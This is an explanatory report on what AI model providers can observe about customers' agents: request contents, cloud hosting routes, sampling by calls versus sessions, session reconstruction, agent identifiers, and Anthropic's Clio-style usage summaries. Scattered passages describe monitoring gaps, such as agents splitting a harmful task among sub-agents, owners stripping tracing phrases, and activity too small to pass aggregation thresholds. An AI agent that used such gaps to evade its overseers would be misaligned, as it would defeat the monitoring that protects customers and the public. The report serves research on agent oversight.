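# What AI model providers can observe about the combined activity of agents running on their models

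## What a model provider handles when a customer's agent runs

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, so that the model's output can lead to actions such as running code, sending a message or paying a bill. Most firms that use agents pay for access to a provider's model instead of training their own. A provider is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on) and serves it to users and customers. Whenever the agent needs the model, the firm's software sends the provider a request over the internet and gets a reply. Each firm knows its own agents well but very little about other firms' agents, while a large provider handles part of the work of agents at thousands of firms.

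That position makes providers an obvious place to look for facts about agents as a whole, such as how many there are, what they do, and how often a person checks their work. How much a provider can learn depends on what a request contains, who operates the computers that process it, what the contract allows, and whether anyone at the provider has tried to find out. A single agent doing a single job can illustrate most of this.

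### One invoice, three requests

Suppose a wholesaler has built an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent calls tools as described in *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. Other providers' interfaces work in broadly the same way.

A supplier emails an invoice for €4,180. The wholesaler's own program selects the message from the mailbox without involving the provider, which learns nothing about the emails the program leaves alone. The program then sends the model a first request containing the wholesaler's standing instructions, written by its engineers (match every invoice to an order before paying it), the text of the email, and descriptions of two tools, one that looks up an order in the ledger and one that issues a payment. Each description gives the tool's name, its purpose in plain words, and a schema, which lists the fields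 the tool expects. The provider receives all of this because the model can only work on text sent to it.

The model has no access to the ledger, so it replies with a tool call, a short structured message that requests one action. This one names the ledger tool and gives the supplier and invoice number. The wholesaler's program runs the query on the wholesaler's own server, then sends the provider a second request containing the whole exchange so far and the query result (order found, €4,180, goods received). The provider now has that one line of the ledger, but not the rest of the ledger or the code that ran the query.

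The next reply names the payment tool, with an amount and a bank account. What happens then is up to the wholesaler's program, and it could do several things:

- pay at once;
- put the payment in a queue, where a finance clerk releases it or strikes it out the next morning;
- send the bank details to another company's model for a fraud check, and pay only if they pass;
- do nothing at all, because this is a test copy with no bank behind it.

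The provider has the same message in all of these cases. A third request may contain a result such as "status: ok", after which the model writes a closing line for the log. But the wholesaler's code produced that result, and the provider has no bank statement to check it against.

Anthropic ran into the same gaps when it studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its researchers could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through. They warned that a human might review an agent's work at a later step even if the agent looked autonomous to them, and they believed that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. A payment order in a provider's records is evidence of little more than that a model produced it.

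Tools that the provider runs itself are an exception. If the invoice agent checks the supplier's website through Anthropic's web search, Anthropic's servers run the search and have both the query and the results. The same applies to code that runs in Anthropic's sandbox. But according to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool-use traffic goes to tools that customers define and run. Even the standard tools for shell commands and file editing, whose schemas Anthropic publishes, run on the customer's side, though their standard names make them easy to recognise in the traffic. OpenAI's interface also lets an agent use tools on servers that outside companies operate, and OpenAI tells its customers that each company's own rules govern the data it receives.

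### Agents, sessions and deployments

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge. They define it as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. This covers both the invoice program and a chatbot that can search the web, regardless of how long the system runs or how much freedom it has. The definition is useful because a provider can apply it without knowing anything about the customer, by checking whether a request includes tools.

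The three requests about the €4,180 invoice make up a session, which is the sequence of requests from one run of an agent on one task. The invoice system that the wholesaler built and uses is a deployment, and a deployment may run thousands of sessions a month. Aggregate agent activity is what all the agents running on a provider's models do together, as distinct from what any one agent does. For example, ten thousand invoice agents might each work exactly as their owners intended and still collectively change when small suppliers get paid.

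The provider receives requests, and Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link those that reach its public interface into sessions.

### Content, metadata and derived signals

A request leaves up to three kinds of record: content, metadata and derived signals. Content is the prompts sent to the model and the outputs it returns, such as the email, the ledger line and the order to pay €4,180. Metadata covers the other facts about the request, such as the account it came from, the time, the model and the number of tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text). According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, every response includes counts of input and output tokens, and the price of a request depends on them. A derived signal is a label or score that software computes from content, such as the "financial transaction, low risk" label a classifier might attach to the invoice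 exchange.

Providers' own terms don't follow this division. OpenAI calls classifier outputs "metadata derived from that customer content". It has another category, system data, for account details, usage statistics, billing and similar information. System data also includes the schemas that customers write to fix the format of a model's answers, so a little of what an engineer writes about a task falls outside customer content.

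Derived signals are still worth separating from ordinary metadata because they carry some of the text's meaning and can be kept longer than the text itself. Customers who use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry platform can choose to have it hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If they do, any prompts and outputs that Anthropic retains stay on Azure infrastructure, while safety classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anthropic keeps safety classifier results even when it has agreed with a customer not to store prompts and outputs.

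A provider can learn different things about the wholesaler from each of the three kinds of record. With metadata alone, it could tell that the account sent 9,000 requests in March, mostly on weekday mornings. It would need content to find out that the agent has a payment tool. A derived signal would tell it only about the things the classifier was designed to check. If the designers included fraud but not approval, nobody can check for approval once the content is gone.

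### Four routes to the same model

Who ends up with these records depends on how the customer reaches the model.

- With a first-party product, an application that the provider runs itself (Claude Code, Codex, ChatGPT), the provider holds the records.
- With a first-party API, the programming interface through which customers' software sends requests directly to the provider, the provider again holds the records, for as long as the customer's terms allow.
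- With a cloud platform, a service such as Amazon Bedrock that resells access to the model, the cloud company usually holds the content.
- With downloadable weights, the files that contain a trained model, whoever runs the model holds the records.

Providers see the most of an agent's activity when the agent is their own product, and the least when a customer downloads the model's weights and runs the model itself. For one study of Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, notes that a firm running the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 model itself does so independently of DeepSeek's data collection systems. If the wholesaler had built its agent on R1 in this way, DeepSeek would not know that the agent existed.

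When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, what the provider can observe depends on which company operates the computers that run the model, and product names don't reliably show which one it is. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the provider's software into accounts that AWS owns and the provider cannot enter, so the provider has no access to logs, prompts or outputs. Amazon's customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, and AWS lists both companies as processors of the data. Google Cloud also offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

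When a firm pays Microsoft for a model, whether the model's developer receives the firm's prompts can depend on which model it chooses. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI for the OpenAI models that Azure sells directly. Claude is in the same catalogue, but every prompt to it goes to a service that Anthropic operates, whichever hosting option the customer picks.

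Some of the most capable models have their own conditions on data retention and sharing. To use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, a customer has to let AWS keep prompts and outputs and have staff review them if needed, but the text does not go to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Google Cloud tells customers that Anthropic requires them to enable sharing of this data with Anthropic, for abuse monitoring, before they use Fable 5 there. How much Anthropic can see of the agents running on Fable 5 therefore depends on which of the two clouds the customer uses.

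### Three senses of "can observe"

People who argue about what providers can observe often mean different things by it. They may mean that the information reaches the provider's computers in a usable form, or that contract and law permit the provider to keep the information or use it for the purpose in question. They may also mean that the provider has built and run software to extract the answer from that information.

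A provider that serves the wholesaler's agent directly can technically read the order to pay, since its own model wrote it. It cannot learn whether the money moved, and changing the contract would not help unless the wholesaler also sent its bank records. A provider may lack permission to examine even text it can technically read. Some customers have OpenAI's approval to keep their prompts and outputs out of the abuse-monitoring logs that OpenAI otherwise generates for every use of its interface. Permission can also be partial. In the 2026 study, privacy constraints barred Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they had Claude classify the tool calls and worked from the labels.

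Of the three, actually analysing the traffic is the easiest to overlook. A provider might process all the traffic from its customers' agents, with full permission to analyse it, and still not know how many agents have a payment tool because nobody has written the query. Anthropic says its own data exists "because we chose to build the infrastructure to collect it".

"Providers cannot see what agents are doing" may be true in any of these senses, and each has a different remedy. If the information never reaches the provider, customers or banks would have to supply it. If a contract prevents the provider from looking, the parties can renegotiate it or a legislature can step in. If nobody has looked, the provider could fix that itself by spending money and staff time.

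### Questions about the aggregate

A provider may not be able to tell how many agents can spend money without a person's approval. Each of the wholesaler's requests includes a description of the payment tool, but may not show the finance clerk's approval queue. The closest published figures come from Anthropic's sample, in which 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Neither figure can be converted into a number of agents, because both are proportions of calls, and a deployment that makes a hundred calls per task counts far more than one that makes two. Both figures also rely on Claude's inferences from context, and when the researchers checked these, they found that Claude often overestimated human involvement.

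To work out how much money agents move in a day, someone would need to know which of their payment orders went through. They would need this information from every provider and from firms that run downloaded models on their own machines.

If a widely used model began to accept a certain kind of forged invoice, many companies could pay one in the same week. Each company would have a record of only its own payment, so the pattern would be visible only to someone who could compare deployments across many customers and thought to do so.

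## Tool calls, sessions and groups of agents as units of observation

A provider that wants to measure agent activity has to choose what to count, and the choice limits what it can find out. To learn how often models order payments, it can count tool calls one at a time. To learn whether a wholesaler's agent looked up an order before paying the invoice, it needs both calls and a way to tell that they came from the same session. If it wants to know how many firms have given an agent access to a bank account, it has to count deployments. When one firm's purchasing agent negotiates with another firm's sales agent, neither session is enough on its own to explain the price they agree on, because each agent works from instructions that the other never receives.

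Using a larger unit of observation usually intrudes more on privacy, because the provider has to link more records about the same customer. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy analyzed single calls for its customers' agents and whole sessions for its own product, Claude Code, and it shows how much the choice of unit matters.

### Single calls from customers' agents

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which thousands of customers run agents they designed themselves. The researchers did not try to infer how those agents were designed and treated each call as a separate event. Claude classified each call using the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that moment. The labels therefore could not reflect anything that happened after the call. The researchers also could not reliably tell whether two calls in the sample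 came from the same session.

By this count, software engineering made up nearly 50% of agent activity. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce followed, each with a few percent at most. Anthropic puts the 95% confidence interval for these shares at under half a percentage point, but that covers only random sampling error, not any mistakes Claude made in sorting calls into industries.

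Anthropic found that 80% of calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8% of actions (about 8,000 in this sample) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on high-complexity ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence. It could not test the second explanation on API traffic because it has no measure of users' experience there.

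How far to trust the 73% depends on which way the labels err. When Anthropic's researchers checked classifications by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. An agent that moderates forum posts, for example, handles plenty of text that people wrote, though none of those people is directing it. If nearly all the errors run in that direction, correcting them can only lower the figure, and Anthropic accordingly treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. (One footnote attaches the bound to the 80% instead, but that figure also counts safeguards other than people, so 73% is the tighter limit.)

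This bound covers only involvement that leaves a trace in the text. Counting people who leave none, like the wholesaler's finance clerk, would raise the share, possibly past 73%. The researchers validated Claude's labels against internal data where they could, but Claude may make different mistakes on a hospital's agent than on the material they checked.

Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level, which left room for considerations that nobody had anticipated but makes the scores useful mainly for comparing actions. Software then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Hidden code for stealing access keys averaged 6.0 for risk.

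Because Anthropic's labels do not separate security tests from real use, a convincing test raises the apparent risk of agents in general. The results can also understate risk because Anthropic's system, to protect privacy, drops groups with too few calls or customers. A dangerous practice at two or three firms would therefore not appear in the results.

### Turns and sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic runs Claude Code itself, so it can follow a session from beginning to end and measure how long Claude works. Its main unit here is the turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes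 in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

Anthropic offers two possible reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work. Both are changes in who was using the product and for what, and similar changes could explain part of the rise. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, which is evidence against better models being the only cause, but much weaker evidence about what the cause was.

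The researchers compared these times with an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic infers, with caveats, that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. One caveat seriously weakens the inference, because METR's five hours is the time a person would need, while the 45 minutes is the time Claude ran. A model that did five hours of human work in twenty minutes would appear in Claude Code's records as a twenty-minute turn, even if it had no unused capacity.

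Session and turn lengths differ even for the same product. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, uses telemetry (automatic usage records) from Claude Code and reports a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, about twice the length of the longest turns in Anthropic's data. A gap is expected because a session can contain many turns, but the two datasets also cover different users.

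Anthropic also used whole sessions to study how users' supervision of Claude changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

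That is plausible, but the experienced users are not representative of beginners. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the tool more from the start. They may also have attempted harder work, which Anthropic mentions as another explanation for the interruptions.

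Anthropic has since changed Claude Code, which makes the approval figures hard to compare with newer data. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, several subscription plans now default to a mode where a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. A rise in unapproved actions after that change would be weak evidence that users trust the agent more.

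Some findings depend on the order of events within a session, so a random sample of calls could not have produced them. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In separate research on Claude Code sessions, Anthropic attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

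All of this describes one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. A programmer can check an agent's work by running the code, but someone supervising an agent that drafts contracts may need a lawyer's skill to check the draft, and may supervise quite differently.

### Half of the calls, 2% of the tasks

A sample of calls can be heavily biased towards deployments that make many of them. If a provider's customers run ten coding tasks of 200 calls each and 500 restaurant bookings of four calls each in one day, coding accounts for half of the calls but only about 2% of the tasks.

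| | Tasks | Calls per task | Calls | Share of calls | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 50% | 2% |
| Booking | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 50% | 98% |

More generally, if coding makes up half of all calls, and the average coding task takes *k* times as many calls as the average non-coding task, then coding makes up 1/(1 + *k*) of tasks. That share is 50% with *k* = 1, about 17% with *k* = 5, and 2% with *k* = 50, as in the table. Anthropic's finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of calls is compatible with any of these. Measuring *k* would require knowing where each task begins and ends.

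The same problem affects the figures on oversight. If a person approves every booking and nobody looks at the coding, 50% of calls and 98% of tasks have a human in the loop. If people instead supervise all the coding and none of the bookings, the share of calls is still 50%, but the share of tasks drops to 2%. Anthropic's 0.8% for irreversible actions is just as hard to convert into a share of tasks. It could come from 125-call tasks that each include one irreversible action, or from five-call tasks of which only one in 25 includes one.

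Real agent runs vary enough in length for this to matter. *Talaria* (2026), a paper on running large models efficiently, examined 445 completed agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. The median run made 11 calls to the model, one in twenty made 49 or more, and the longest made 187. A call picked at random would be 17 times as likely to come from the longest run as from a median one, even though the tasks are all of one kind. The 200-call coding task in the table is unusually long by this standard, although the paper counts calls to the model, which may not exactly match the number of tool calls.

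Reports of Anthropic's study have confused the two units. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is a claim about where agents exist, which a share of tool calls can't support. In the example, nearly every task is a booking.

The better unit depends on the question. Someone worried about accidents might prefer calls, since each call is another chance for a mistake, while someone who wants to know how many errands people hand over to agents needs tasks. The hard part of converting calls to tasks is finding out which calls belong to the same session. After that, each call can be weighted by one divided by the number of calls in its session, so the 2,000 coding calls add up to ten tasks and the 2,000 booking calls to 500.

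### Joining requests into sessions

When Anthropic published its study, it called for industry-wide research on linking requests into sessions while preserving privacy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did some of this in *SMetric*, though their aim was to distribute work among the computers at Bailian, the model-serving platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. They examined two hours of traffic from a commercial coding agent on 29 May 2026. The requests had no session number, so the researchers reconstructed the sessions afterwards.

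Reconstruction is possible because each request normally repeats the whole conversation so far, as the invoice agent's did. A request that begins with the full text of an earlier one is therefore very probably its continuation. The researchers' records contained hashes, which are short codes computed from passages of text, instead of readable prompts. Requests can still be matched because identical passages produce identical hashes.

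Because Wang and colleagues had session data, they could report that the busiest 25% of sessions accounted for more than 80% of the tokens, and that agents sent most of the requests without a person prompting each one. Anthropic could not determine either from its sample of single API calls.

Linking requests by matching their conversation histories may be harder for Anthropic than for Bailian, whose traffic came from subscribers to one coding product. Those subscribers' agents mostly add to the end of a conversation. On a general API, some customers' programs will shorten or rewrite the history between requests, so it no longer matches the earlier version. Even coding agents do this when a conversation grows too long and the model has to summarise it. Wang and colleagues add that intermediaries may hide where a request came from, and that using records of past requests to link new ones as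 they arrive is typically impractical because the records grow with the number of active sessions.

A provider could roughly count sessions without linking requests to each other. Wang and colleagues infer how far a session has progressed from the number of earlier messages in a request, so they can identify opening requests. A provider that sampled only opening requests would have roughly one per session. Because each request describes the agent's tools, the provider could then estimate what proportion of sessions had a payment tool available, but not how many used it. It would also have to allow for summarised conversations that look like new ones.

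Hashes reveal less than prompts do, but they are not anonymous. Anyone who has a document can compute its hash and check whether a customer sent it, and matching hashes from two accounts show that both used the same text. Deleting hashes quickly would reduce the risk. In Bailian's traffic, about 90% of the reuse of earlier text happened within roughly 100 seconds, so a provider could probably link most requests and delete the hashes within minutes. But this would split sessions that had longer pauses, often because they were waiting for a person to reply. The provider would then underestimate how long supervised sessions last, and accurate figures for those sessions are needed to study human oversight.

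Requests that don't include the conversation are harder to group into sessions. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) divides a log of more than 14 million search requests into 3.97 million sessions. The researchers grouped queries by internet address, used software to judge whether each query continued an earlier one, and started a new session after a ten-minute gap. Spot checks suggested that the sessions were generally coherent. The method requires keeping addresses and analysing the meaning of searches, which is much more intrusive than comparing hashes. It could also combine queries from two agents into one session if they share a server and work on similar subjects.

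Customers could supply the links themselves. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (October 2026) announced traces for its managed agents, its ordinary API and its software development kits. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what a program does, and a trace links the steps of one job. Developers use traces mainly to find faults in their own systems. If Anthropic also received and analysed them, it could follow sessions that it could not reconstruct in February. But it would also learn the order, timing and structure of its customers' systems, which some customers would regard as trade secrets.

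*Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a fuller but more expensive record, a standard log of each session that contains the prompts, the model's reasoning, its replies, and every tool call with its arguments and results. An optional field for a stable agent identifier would let a researcher follow one agent across many sessions. For the invoice agent, the log would include the supplier's email, the ledger line and the bank details, but it would not show whether the payment arrived.

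### Several agents working for one customer

Suppose the wholesaler adds a second agent that follows up on late deliveries. To study the two together, a provider has to tell them apart and work out when one affects the other.

Account records can help tell agents apart. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, organisations have been able since 29 October 2026 to break down their token use by workspace, by API key (the password a program uses to reach the model), and by the user or service account behind each request. A customer that gives every agent its own key gets separate totals for each agent. These totals don't show what the agents read or wrote. A key also doesn't always correspond to one agent, because a customer can run twenty agents on one key or one agent on several.

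An agent that starts other agents leaves more evidence. In the Bailian traffic, Wang and colleagues found agents that started sub-agents, each in its own session that began with the parent's conversation. A provider can use this shared text to link the sessions. If the parent had given the sub-agent new instructions instead, the sessions would have no common opening to match.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an explicit identifier could connect the activity of sub-agents to the original agent. It gives the example of an agent that divides a harmful task among sub-agents, so that each part may look harmless on its own. The paper also notes that attackers could use identifiers to single out particular agents and the people they work for, or steal an identifier and act under it.

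An identifier for one customer's agents can reveal fairly little. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation or service, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. If each request carried a random local number assigned to its agent, the provider could group the wholesaler's sessions by agent without naming anyone outside the firm. The model's name would not be enough to tell the agents apart. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents built from the same release share a version tag and a hash of the model's weights, so these details only narrow down which agent it is.

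Identifiers don't show whether one agent influenced another. For example, one of the wholesaler's two agents might leave a note for the other in a shared database. The note would appear in the first agent's tool call and later in a tool result sent with a request from the second, so a provider with both texts could match them. To find such notes in general, the provider would have to compare each of the customer's sessions with all the others and keep the content, or at least hashes of it, for as long as a note might go unread. If the delivery agent runs on another company's model, each provider has only one side of the exchange.

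### Agents that belong to different customers

The negotiation between a purchasing agent and a sales agent presents the same difficulty, and it also involves a second customer who has not given consent. If both firms use the same provider, an offer appears as output in one account and as input in the other. The provider could in principle match the two, but only by searching one customer's confidential text for passages from another's. If the firms use different providers, neither provider has both sets of instructions, and the two would need a common identifier to know that their records concern the same negotiation.

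Standards for communication between agents have advanced faster than ways of observing it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists A2A, a protocol through which agents exchange messages and coordinate tasks. Version 1.0, which the Linux Foundation released in March 2026, specifies "agent cards" in which agents describe themselves to others. However, the messages travel between the systems of the firms running the agents, and reach a model provider only if an agent's program puts them into a prompt. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole process of establishing who authorised an agent and what it may pass on to others.

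Several proposals would have agents carry identification wherever they go, and they differ in how much they disclose and to whom.

- *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) would have an agent tell each website which system it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. The user may remain anonymous, but every site still learns the purpose of the visit. The declarations would need cryptographic signatures, since an agent could otherwise pretend to be another.
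- *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a global identifier linked to the agent's creator, deployer and owner, its model and software version, and optionally the other software it depends on. Anyone allowed to read the full record would learn a lot about how a firm had built its agent.
- *MAGIQ* (2026) gives a central service the job of introducing agents to one another. An agent that wants to contact another submits both identities. The service checks that the owners' policies allow the contact, returns signed access details, and deducts one from the number of contacts still permitted.

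Of these, MAGIQ comes closest to providing data on groups of agents, because its central service would have a record of who had permission to contact whom and how often, without needing the messages themselves. But a list of which firms' agents approach which others is close to a list of customers, suppliers and merger talks, all held in one place. Websites that read agents' declarations would each have a smaller part of this information, and model providers might have none of it.

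An investigator can trace a particular agent without it being permanently identified. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where the victim of a harmful agent can see what it does but not who runs it, while the provider has the account but doesn't know about the harm. In the paper's scheme, an authorised body such as a police force places a distinctive phrase, perhaps an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The agent's program then passes the phrase to the model as part of a prompt. The provider searches its logs for the phrase within a narrow period and identifies the account.

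A malicious owner might rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, so the researchers also use features that the agent needs to do its job, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. They report near-perfect detection with simple codes when nobody is trying to evade them, and good results against owners who try to evade detection.

The scheme discloses little about anyone else, since the provider searches for one phrase over a short period and the requests are subject to audit. But it requires the provider to keep prompts and outputs long enough to search them, and to keep the search secret from the customer. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the provider logs a session identifier for every call, but requests to Bailian had none. Without one, the search would still identify an account, but might not identify which of the many agents running on it was involved.

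The same kind of search could produce counts. If a researcher published a page containing a unique phrase and several providers each reported how many accounts had received it, the total would show roughly how widely agents on those providers' models had read the page, and no provider would have to hand over a prompt. This might be one of the easier ways to study agents that never communicate but respond to the same thing, such as a forged invoice or a false rumour about a bank. Conversation identifiers would not link these agents, because they share no conversation.

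## How usage records are summarised without staff reading them

In 2024, Claude's users were already sending millions of messages a day, far more than Anthropic's staff could read, and many contained sensitive personal or business information. For both reasons, Anthropic had Claude do the reading instead. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that turns a large sample of conversations into a list of activities, each with a name, a short description and a count. Anthropic still uses the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and outside researchers have tried both to improve on its privacy protections and to break them.

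### From a conversation to a map

Clio starts from a random sample. To get a general picture of Claude.ai, Anthropic drew one million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024, each with an equal chance of selection. For some other analyses, it sampled Claude's replies and kept one per conversation. That method over-represents long conversations, much as a sample of tool calls over-represents long tasks.

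Suppose the sample includes a conversation in which a baker in Leeds asks for help with a letter to a flour mill that has billed her twice. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic calls the attributes it extracts from a conversation facets. Ordinary code can compute the simpler ones, such as the number of turns. For open-ended facets, the model is instructed to use at most two sentences and to leave out all proper nouns, including names and places, so the answer might be "The user asked for help disputing a duplicate invoice."

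Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k*-means sorts the embeddings into *k* groups by assigning each one to the nearest of *k* central points, moving each point to the average of its group, and repeating. There can be many thousands of groups. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they could help someone work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

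A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest from outside it, so that it can tell what sets the cluster apart, and writes a two-sentence description and a title of up to ten words. Clio drops clusters that have too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model then scores the remaining clusters for privacy, from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that contain private information. A cluster can stay with a score of 3, which means its details might narrow the candidates to a few thousand people. Tamkin and colleagues also count facts about a small organisation, such as a 15-person business, as private.

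Finally, Claude groups the clusters under broader headings until there are a few dozen headings at the top. An analyst can browse them as a tree or a zoomable map, and might go from "business correspondence" to "dispute invoices with suppliers" without seeing the baker's letter. Anthropic estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

The published results covered only Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans. They excluded Team and Enterprise customers and all API users, and therefore every agent that businesses had built on the API. Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety investigations, which includes some API traffic. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that a small number of authorised staff can trace that version's results to individual accounts.

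### What Anthropic tested

To check Clio, Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations and compared them with Claude's summaries. Half were chosen at random and half came from those that safety systems had flagged. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most errors involved long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

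To test Clio end to end, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Anthropic attributes some of that drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test conversations worse.

This test was easier than Clio's normal work because the researchers supplied the 20 correct headings for sorting the small clusters it had formed. When Clio had to invent the headings itself, the results were mostly sensible, though it put many questions about geopolitics in a group that also covered troubleshooting technology. Claude also wrote the test conversations, which may have made them easier for it to summarise than real ones.

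The privacy test used the same automated auditor that Clio uses to remove clusters. It found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. (The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in the text and 25,000 in its table of runs.) The auditor scored 98% on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained fictional private details that the researchers had planted. But the auditor will miss any kind of identifying detail it can't recognise, both when Clio is in use and when Anthropic tests it.

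### From one-week samples to continuous sampling

Since 2024, Anthropic has extended the method to business traffic, agents and outside researchers. For its January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts from Claude.ai and the first-party API.

Each report in this series used to draw on about a week of data. Anthropic's March report (2026), for example, used data from 5 to 12 February. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it now samples conversations every day, which lets it follow usage by the hour. Early daily samples showed a surge in tax questions just before the US filing deadline in April, which a sample from February could not have shown. If agents at many firms began paying the same forged invoice, a one-week sample taken every few months would probably miss that too.

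According to the June report, chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more and more sessions consist of long agentic tasks. Such sessions fit poorly into a system that puts each conversation in a single cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations already span several topics. An agent that reads the post, pays three invoices and reorders flour in one session would get only one description.

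In August, Anthropic (2026) published results from a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received clusters and counts but not the conversations. Anthropic's staff ran the queries and read every cluster description before releasing it. The pilot again left out Team, Enterprise and API customers (Anthropic, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026). METR's sample came from Claude Code, but only from consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

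### Fixed categories

A provider can also choose categories in advance and have software count how many messages fall into each. OpenAI does this for Signals, its public statistics on ChatGPT. According to OpenAI (2026), software strips identifying details from messages, and then classifiers label each message by, for example, whether it relates to work and whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is expressing themselves. No one reads the conversations to produce the figures. OpenAI leaves out users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training.

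The first release of Signals covered only consumer accounts, and OpenAI acknowledged that it probably underrepresented enterprise use. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures under an open licence. OpenAI now has a separate enterprise dataset that includes agentic work.

Fixed categories are better than clusters for following a trend. Two runs of Anthropic's system on the same conversations produce different clusters, so an activity may seem to shrink only because the cluster boundaries moved. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with set categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to illustrate what each category contains. But a classifier that sorts messages into "asking", "doing" and "expressing" can't reveal a new activity, such as agents negotiating with each other over freight.

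### What an aggregation minimum removes

Neither company reports on small groups. Suppose a provider reports an activity only if at least 50 accounts engage in it. If three very large customers built agents that set hotel prices, the results would omit this activity even if the agents ran six million sessions a month, because only three accounts are involved. An activity with only sixty sessions would be reported if each session came from a different account.

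The rule is justified because, if the provider published the total for hotel pricing, each of the three firms could subtract its own sessions and learn its two rivals' combined use of agents. But those three firms might together set the price of a large share of a city's hotel rooms, and someone studying agents would want to know about that kind of combined effect.

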